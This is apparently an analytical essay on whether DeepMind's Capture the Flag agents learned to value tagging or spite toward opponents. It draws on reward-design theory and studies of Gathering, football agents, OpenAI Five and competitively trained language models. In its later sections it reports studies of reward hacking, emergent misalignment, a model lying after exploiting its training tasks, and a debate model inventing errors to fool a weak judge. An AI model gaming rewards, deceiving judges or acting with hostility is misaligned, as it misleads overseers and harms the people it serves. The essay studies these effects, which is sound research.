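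The second reason for doubt is that tagging always had a possible use. Every opponent in training could take a flag or tag the agent, so skill at the game is enough to explain a tendency to tag them, without any further motive. But for the same reason, training gave the agents no occasion to learn the difference between useful tags and tags in general. The training games therefore fit both a motive to win and a general rule of tagging opponents. If an opponent became harmless, we would expect an agent with the motive to win to ignore them and an agent with the general rule to keep tagging them.

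Ranking also gives agents less incentive to harm opponents in Capture the Flag than in Oesterheld's tournament, where harming an opponent at no loss to oneself improves a player's rank. In Capture the Flag, tagging an opponent after the result is beyond doubt changes nobody's rating. Selection on match results therefore favours harm only as far as it helps to win, and any hostility beyond that would have to come from the internal reward or from overgeneralisation. Selection doesn't remove this extra hostility if it has little effect on winning.

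Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help achieve it. The FTW reward table is a clear example, because a tag is a means of winning but earns its own reward. An agent that took this reward at face value would treat tagging as an end.

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is best understood as something that changes the network. When an agent receives reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. Nothing in this process requires the agent to represent the reward or to want it. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later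 learn that the button exists, but it has never received reward for thinking about it, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

He also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that care about that above all else. Selection equally favors agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies the reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, training also selects for agents that go to red objects.

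The essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly in response to reward, without a learned model of the environment. The inner level of FTW training is one of these methods, so the argument applies to it reasonably well. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to the essay, cites the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

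Turner's argument is a weaker defence than it seems on the question about opponents, however, because it makes it less likely that the agents wanted the reward for tagging, but no less likely that they wanted to tag. The robot in his example ends up caring about putting rubbish away because training reinforced that, and an agent rewarded for tags could end up caring about tags in the same way. If gwern is right that the agent pursues the reward, it still has a reason to make useless tags.

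The argument also applies to winning. No FTW network ever received a reward for winning, and PBT only selected for it, as evolution selected for reproduction. So we can't treat a wish to win as the default and require special evidence only for hostility. The agents may have wanted neither to win nor to harm opponents, and may instead have had habits, such as running to flags and firing at nearby opponents, that together won games.

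On balance, these arguments make it quite plausible that the agents had a modest liking for tagging opponents, and much less plausible that they were spiteful. The internal reward directly favoured tagging, and a small excess of it would have survived selection. Spite would also require the network to represent what opponents want. The Center says it would become less concerned if extensive training among other agents did not produce motives based on such representations.

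### Tests that would separate the motives

In a useful test, harming the opponent must either hurt the agent's chances of winning or not improve them, and the agent must be able to tell. Each of the following tests gives the agent a better option than harming the opponent.

| Situation | An agent that only wants to win | An agent that likes tagging | An agent that wants opponents harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
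| An opponent who can't affect the result is off the agent's route | Stays on its route | Goes to tag | Goes to tag |
| Hits register but have no consequence for the opponent | Stays on its route | Goes to tag | Stays on its route |
| A switch off the route traps a harmless opponent without a tag | Ignores the switch | Ignores the switch | Uses the switch |
| The lead is safe, and unused shots carry over to the next game | Saves its shots | Fires | Fires |

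Harmless opponents should have an aim of their own, such as collecting tokens that don't count towards the match. Otherwise, it is unclear how being tagged would set them back. The switch offers the setback alone, because a tag combines it with the act of hitting.

Even a one-capture lead can be safe. Suppose the shortest trip between the bases takes ten seconds. If the leading team's flag is in its base with less than ten seconds left, no opponent has time to carry it home. The agents would need to see the score and a clock on their screens, and play enough games to learn what they mean. If unused shots carried over to the next game, agents would have a reason to save them even after the result was settled.

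The researchers would need to continue training the FTW agents with some harmless opponents, marked by a distinctive colour, and give no reward for tagging them. The trained networks no longer learn, so without this training, an agent that tagged a harmless opponent in these situations might just have failed to recognise that the opponent was harmless. The existing table has only one entry for tagging any player without a flag, so the harmless opponents would need their own entry, set to zero.

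A habit should then fade as the agent gains experience. If the detours were still common after thousands of games, but less common towards moving objects that were not players, habit and curiosity would be poor explanations. The researchers should also check that the agent still tags dangerous opponents as often as before. If it tagged both kinds of opponent less often, it would have become less interested in tagging and would not have learned to tell them apart.

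Another experiment would test whether selecting agents on relative performance produces hostility, as the Center proposes. One of the Center's suggestions for reducing spite is to select on absolute performance instead. DeepMind's method could train a second population that PBT selects for the number of flags a team captures, whatever the other team does. If the Center is right, these agents should make fewer detours that hurt their own team to reach harmless opponents than agents selected for winning. The two populations would need similar internal rewards for tags, or the rewards could also explain any difference.

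Fetch can't replace any of these tests because it has no opponents. N is therefore zero for every policy, so the term L·N disappears and the value of L doesn't affect how an agent ranks its options.

### Availability of the agents

Running these tests on the original agents would require their trained networks. In the preprint and DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues don't announce a release of the training code or networks, or report an independent replication. This is weak evidence that there has been no release or replication, since researchers sometimes release code later or share it on request, and others may have repeated the work since. The evolved reward tables are only partly public, because the preprint plots three of the 13 weights.

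The preprint gives much of what a new attempt would need, including the 13 events with their signs, the starting ranges for the rewards and learning settings, the network designs and the procedure for generating indoor maps. The amount of play is large but feasible, since 1,920 arenas running at normal game speed could play the population's roughly 3.4 million games in about six days if the learners can keep up.

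But a new population would not be the same as DeepMind's. Anyone repeating the training would have to decide how to interpret the 70 per cent rule for copying and whether to draw each event's starting reward separately at random. The second choice determines whether some agents begin with a much larger reward for tags than for captures, so it could affect the new agents' tendency to tag.

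## Experiments on other agents that separate the two motives

Retraining the FTW agents with harmless opponents would be the most direct test of their motives. Other agents trained under conditions the FTW agents never experienced already provide some evidence. In one game, tagging a rival earns no reward. In another, players cannot disable an opponent. In a third, the designers set the reward for a kill and how much teammates shared their rewards.

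### Tagging that earns nothing

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses reward from the removal itself, so the only benefit of removing the other agent is the chance to collect apples without competition.

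The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. The paper plots the firing rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

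A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose that removing the rival lets an agent collect x extra apples per step for N steps. With the study's default discount factor of 0.99, the removal is worth

x(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᴺ⁻¹) = 100x(1 − 0.99ᴺ)

If x is 0.05, removing the rival for 25 steps is worth about 1.1 apples, and removing it for 100 steps is worth about 3.2. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, x is zero and a tag is worth nothing, however long the rival stays away. Aiming also takes time that the agent could have spent picking apples.

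Agents that discounted the future less fired more, as expected from the calculation. With a discount factor of 0.9, removing an opponent for 25 steps would be worth less than half an apple. When apples were very plentiful, even the agents that discounted the future least did not learn to attack.

Agents with larger networks also fired more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so this doesn't mean that more capable agents are more hostile. Leibo and colleagues also trained agents on Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves can earn more by catching their prey together. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in that game, because teamwork was the harder skill.

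Gathering therefore provides good evidence that agents can learn to harm a rival purely as a means. But the researchers compared agents trained in different conditions, rather than testing whether one aggressive agent stopped firing when apples became plentiful, as the definition of objective-directed behaviour requires. An agent trained with scarce apples might well keep firing out of habit.

They came close to running this test. To work out the game's payoffs, they matched aggressive agents from the scarce settings with peaceful ones from the plentiful settings, apparently under each combination of conditions. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The paper reports the rewards from these games but not the number of shots, which would have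 shown whether the aggressive agents held their fire when there was nothing to gain.

At the end of training, the agents still took one action in ten at random, and firing the beam was one of eight possible actions. If they also did this when the researchers measured firing, about 1.25 per cent of actions would have been random shots, even from an agent with no use for the beam.

### Football without contact

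The football players in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* can't remove an opponent, because the researchers switched off physical contact between players. Two teams of two play until the first goal or for 45 seconds. PBT adjusted the rewards for scoring, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opposing goal, and the penalty for conceding, none of which rewarded a player for doing anything to another player.

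To measure how much an agent depended on the other players, the researchers asked how differently it would have acted if one of them had been somewhere else. At each step, they replaced one part of what the agent observed, such as its teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives. They then measured how far the agent's action probabilities moved. Averaged over the alternatives, this is roughly

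(1/10) · Σₖ D(π(a | x, m) ‖ π(a | x, mₖ))

where m is the teammate's true position, mₖ is one of the alternatives, x is everything else the agent observes and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of zero means that the agent ignores its teammate's position. The researchers call the measure counterfactual policy divergence.

The ball had the most influence throughout. For the first 5 billion steps, the agents mostly chased the ball, and the other players' influence stayed level. It then began to grow. The teammate had more influence than either opponent, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. The researchers conclude that agents learn to use a teammate before they pay attention to opponents.

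That conclusion needs some care because there are two opponents, and their combined influence could have been as large as the teammate's. The paper also describes the gap between teammate and opponents as widening later in training "as opponents become increasingly relevant", which is puzzling because one would expect the gap to narrow.

A high score for opponents would not have been a sign of hostility either. If an agent changes its pass because an opponent is in the way, its behavior depends on that opponent's position. The same is true if it goes after the opponent as an end in itself, though an agent with that motive would have little to do in this game, since it can only take the ball away or score.

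The researchers also tested passing directly by giving an agent the ball, with both opponents in front of it and its teammate on the left or the right. After five billion steps of training, the agent always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate was. After 80 billion steps, it looked for a pass, and its actions depended on its teammate's side. The number of completed passes in 100 trials ranged from 0 to 76 across the two stages of training and the two sides. This meets the first condition for adaptation given earlier, because the agent acted differently when only its teammate had moved.

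As PBT evolved the rewards, the reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others, and the agents stopped fixating on the ball. PBT can therefore shrink a reward for a means to winning once it is no longer useful. In Capture the Flag, the relative reward for tagging doubled, which suggests that tagging stayed useful as the agents improved, unless the increase was due to chance.

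To check for chance, the football researchers repeated one experiment with three different random starting points and looked for settings that changed in the same way each time. A setting that made no difference to winning should have changed differently from run to run. Repeating FTW training three times would show whether the tagging reward rises every time.

### Kills and shared rewards in Dota 2

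OpenAI, another AI company, trained a team of agents called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each agent controls one character, called a hero. The team beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI's staff chose the rewards by hand, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list them in full. These are the ones most relevant to fighting:

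| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| The hero dies | −1 | That hero |
| The hero kills an opposing hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| The hero gains one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| The hero gains one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| The hero goes from full health to none | −2 | That hero |

The negative reward for a kill doesn't mean that OpenAI discouraged killing. A kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own, and OpenAI deducted 0.6 to keep the total from being too high. A hundred units of gold are enough to cancel the deduction. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, for example, the hero receives

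300 × 0.006 + 200 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.6

Kills also earned a second, less visible reward, because OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. When a hero died, its reward fell by 1 and its team's average by 0.2, so all five opponents gained 0.2, whoever made the kill. If the hero had started at full health, the damage that led to its death added another 0.4 to each opponent's reward.

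The FTW agents received nothing when a teammate tagged an opponent. OpenAI Five's reward comes closer to rewarding opponents' misfortunes, because it subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each agent's own, so every agent gains when an opponent dies. But OpenAI added the subtraction because only one team can win, and it applies in the same way to gold, buildings and everything else in the reward table.

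Teammates also share rewards, to a degree that OpenAI called team spirit. If ρᵢ is the reward a hero has earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the level of team spirit. The kill worth 1.6 would be divided as follows:

| Team spirit | The hero who made the kill | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

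Sharing changes each agent's incentives without changing the total reward. With a team spirit of 1, an agent gains as much from helping a teammate make the kill as from making it.

At the very start of training, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues explain that individual rewards make it clearer to a beginner which of its actions worked. They expected full sharing to be best later in training, but their comparison covers only the early part. It also measures only skill, so it can't show whether agents that shared rewards fought less or chose their fights better.

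OpenAI's appendix on rewards reports a run in which agents received a reward only for the result of the game, and none for kills. It doesn't report a run with a different value for kills. The agents rewarded only for the result learned to beat a scripted player consistently, although they needed far more practice than agents with the full set of rewards. Judging from their games, Berner and colleagues thought they played the early part less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. These agents learned to fight because fighting wins games, much as the Gathering agents learned to tag because it got them apples.

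The comparison agents that DeepMind rewarded only for the result learned nothing. One likely reason is that they gave little weight to distant rewards. For the FTW agents and their baselines, a reward lost half its weight if it was 4.6 seconds away, compared with nearly 40 minutes in the OpenAI experiment. DeepMind's result therefore shows only that these agents could not learn from such a distant reward, not that agents need a reward for tags to learn tagging.

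Other observations suggest that OpenAI Five sometimes fought more than was good for it. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together on one of the three paths between the bases and fought any opponent they met. According to Berner and colleagues, this earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources on the other two paths. The researchers began assigning heroes to paths and penalising them for leaving, though a later comparison showed that this had made little difference.

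This is closer to opponent-directed behaviour than anything in the published FTW results, because the fighting hurt the team. But a liking for fights is only one possible explanation. The agents may have been too short-sighted to value the other paths, or found it safer to stay together. They also seem to have waited for opponents to come to them.

In the first game against the world champions, most of OpenAI Five's heroes left a tower they were attacking and chased the human players who had come to save it a fair distance. The tower fell anyway. Such a chase can be useful because it keeps the defenders away and may end in a kill. OpenAI Five estimates its chance of winning as it plays, so comparing those estimates at similar moments with and without a chase would give a rough idea of whether chasing helped.

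Berner and colleagues also accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero improved its play. The altered version won about 55 per cent of games against the original. The researchers believe training had not produced this improvement because both versions earned about the same reward from the table. An agent can evidently keep a habit that makes it lose more games if the habit doesn't reduce its reward.

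### Language models that learn by competing

Whether competition makes an agent more harmful elsewhere is a separate question. Researchers could test this by training a model in a competitive game and comparing its behavior on a different task before and after, using the same prompt (the text that tells the model what to do). They would also need a second model with a similar amount of non-competitive training. Ordinary training can change how models treat each other. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of seven language models by having copies of each model play each other for 200 rounds. Showing the models more of the past rounds reduced cooperation, and later stages of training made the decline steeper.

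The closest study of competitive training is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then reinforced the message that most people preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another language model checked the results for harmful content, with these results for that version:

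| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

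Nine of the ten figures rose, but Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. Some of the increases were tiny. The researchers tested the models on 1,024 products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about nine pitches to 13. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

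El and Zou compared the same models before and after training, and the models had instructions to remain truthful, so the changes seem to come from the training rather than the prompt. It is less clear that competition caused them, because a model trained to please an audience without a rival might also have started to exaggerate. The harm falls on the audience. A rival loses the audience's vote, but El and Zou did not measure whether making the rival lose was one of the model's goals. They measured harm only in the tasks the models had trained on, so their results don't show that it carries over to other tasks.

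*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) separates the effects of training and prompt more directly. One model, Alice, solves a maths problem, and another, Bob, criticises the solution in front of a judge. The researchers told one of the players to mislead, then trained both to win. Alice began by giving wrong answers as instructed, but later solved the problems correctly, probably because that was the easier way to win. With a weak judge, however, training did not stop Bob from inventing errors in Alice's work. Competition removed the harmful behaviour only where it lost debates, and PBT should likewise have removed excessive tagging only where it lost matches.

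The players' rewards also affect whether they learn to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models trained on games where cooperation helps both players but each can gain by exploiting the other. The models learned to exploit when trained on their own rewards and to cooperate when trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Adding the rewards together can't work for Capture the Flag, because the two teams' results always add up to the same total.

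### Effects outside the training task

Outside competitive games, evidence is mixed on whether harmful behaviour carries over. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, made it behave badly in many others, while training on good advice did not. When the bad examples were insecure code instead, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the effect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also did worse on general safety tests.

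*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports close to null results from training models to have a particular character and then rewarding them for misbehaving. Afterwards, the models took harmful actions somewhat more often in a test where they acted on their own, but the most extreme kinds of general misbehaviour stayed near zero. One model also lied more after learning to exploit its tasks, but ordinary training on fixing software bugs had raised lying too, so the increase cannot simply be attributed to the rewards for misbehaviour.

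Some language models favour their own group without competitive training. In an example from *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), the researchers told a model that it belonged to Group A and asked it to divide points between two students. When the students were from different groups, it gave 19 points to the one from Group A and took 14 from the other. When both were from the same group, it treated them equally. The same model made all these choices, so the difference comes from the group labels in the prompt.

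*neuralFOMO* (2025) includes an exchange that looks more like spite. After an aggressive move by its opponent, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce the opponent's score. But this is one illustrative exchange, and the model may have done this to deter further aggression or because it treated finishing ahead as the goal.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the leading models from the AI company Anthropic mostly cooperated even in the last round of a repeated game, when cooperation can no longer be rewarded and people usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Models from different companies had similar competitive skill but varied in their willingness to cooperate. The paper attributes this variation to how each company trains its models, but that is an interpretation, not the result of a controlled experiment.

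No published study seems to have trained teams against other teams and then tested how the agents treat members of either side outside the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) covers competition between groups, but its agents revise written plans between games and their networks don't change. Developers do train language models through competition in zero-sum games, and *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up this approach. Researchers could therefore test such models before and after training.

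### How far the results carry over to FTW

Gathering is the most useful comparison for tagging. Its results make it plausible that the FTW agents would have learned some tagging without any reward for it. They would probably have learned it more slowly, because a Gathering agent can pick the extra apples within a few steps, while a tag in Capture the Flag can take much longer to bring any benefit. They would also have had more reason to tag, because only one team can win at Capture the Flag, whereas two Gathering agents can both do well when apples are plentiful.

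The football agents trained in much the same way as the FTW agents, so their results make it more likely that FTW agents also learned to adapt to their teammates. But they provide little evidence about the effect of tagging, because an agent rewarded for removing opponents might learn to attend more to them than to its teammate. Researchers would also need to adapt the measure for FTW agents, because they could apply it only to a football agent without memory. Changing what an FTW agent sees at one step would not change what its recurrent networks remember from earlier steps.

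OpenAI Five gives the best reason to suspect that rewards for fighting left the FTW agents with a liking for it. For a time, OpenAI Five fought at the expense of its long-term interests. The FTW agents were even more short-sighted, which makes the same mistake more likely. But PBT could lower an FTW agent's reward for tagging if tagging made the agent lose games, and OpenAI Five had fixed rewards set by hand.

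The language model studies apply least to the FTW agents, because the models in those studies were trained on a great deal of human writing about rivals, revenge and loyalty, and the FTW agents were not. A prompt that mentions groups may be enough to make a language model imitate that writing.
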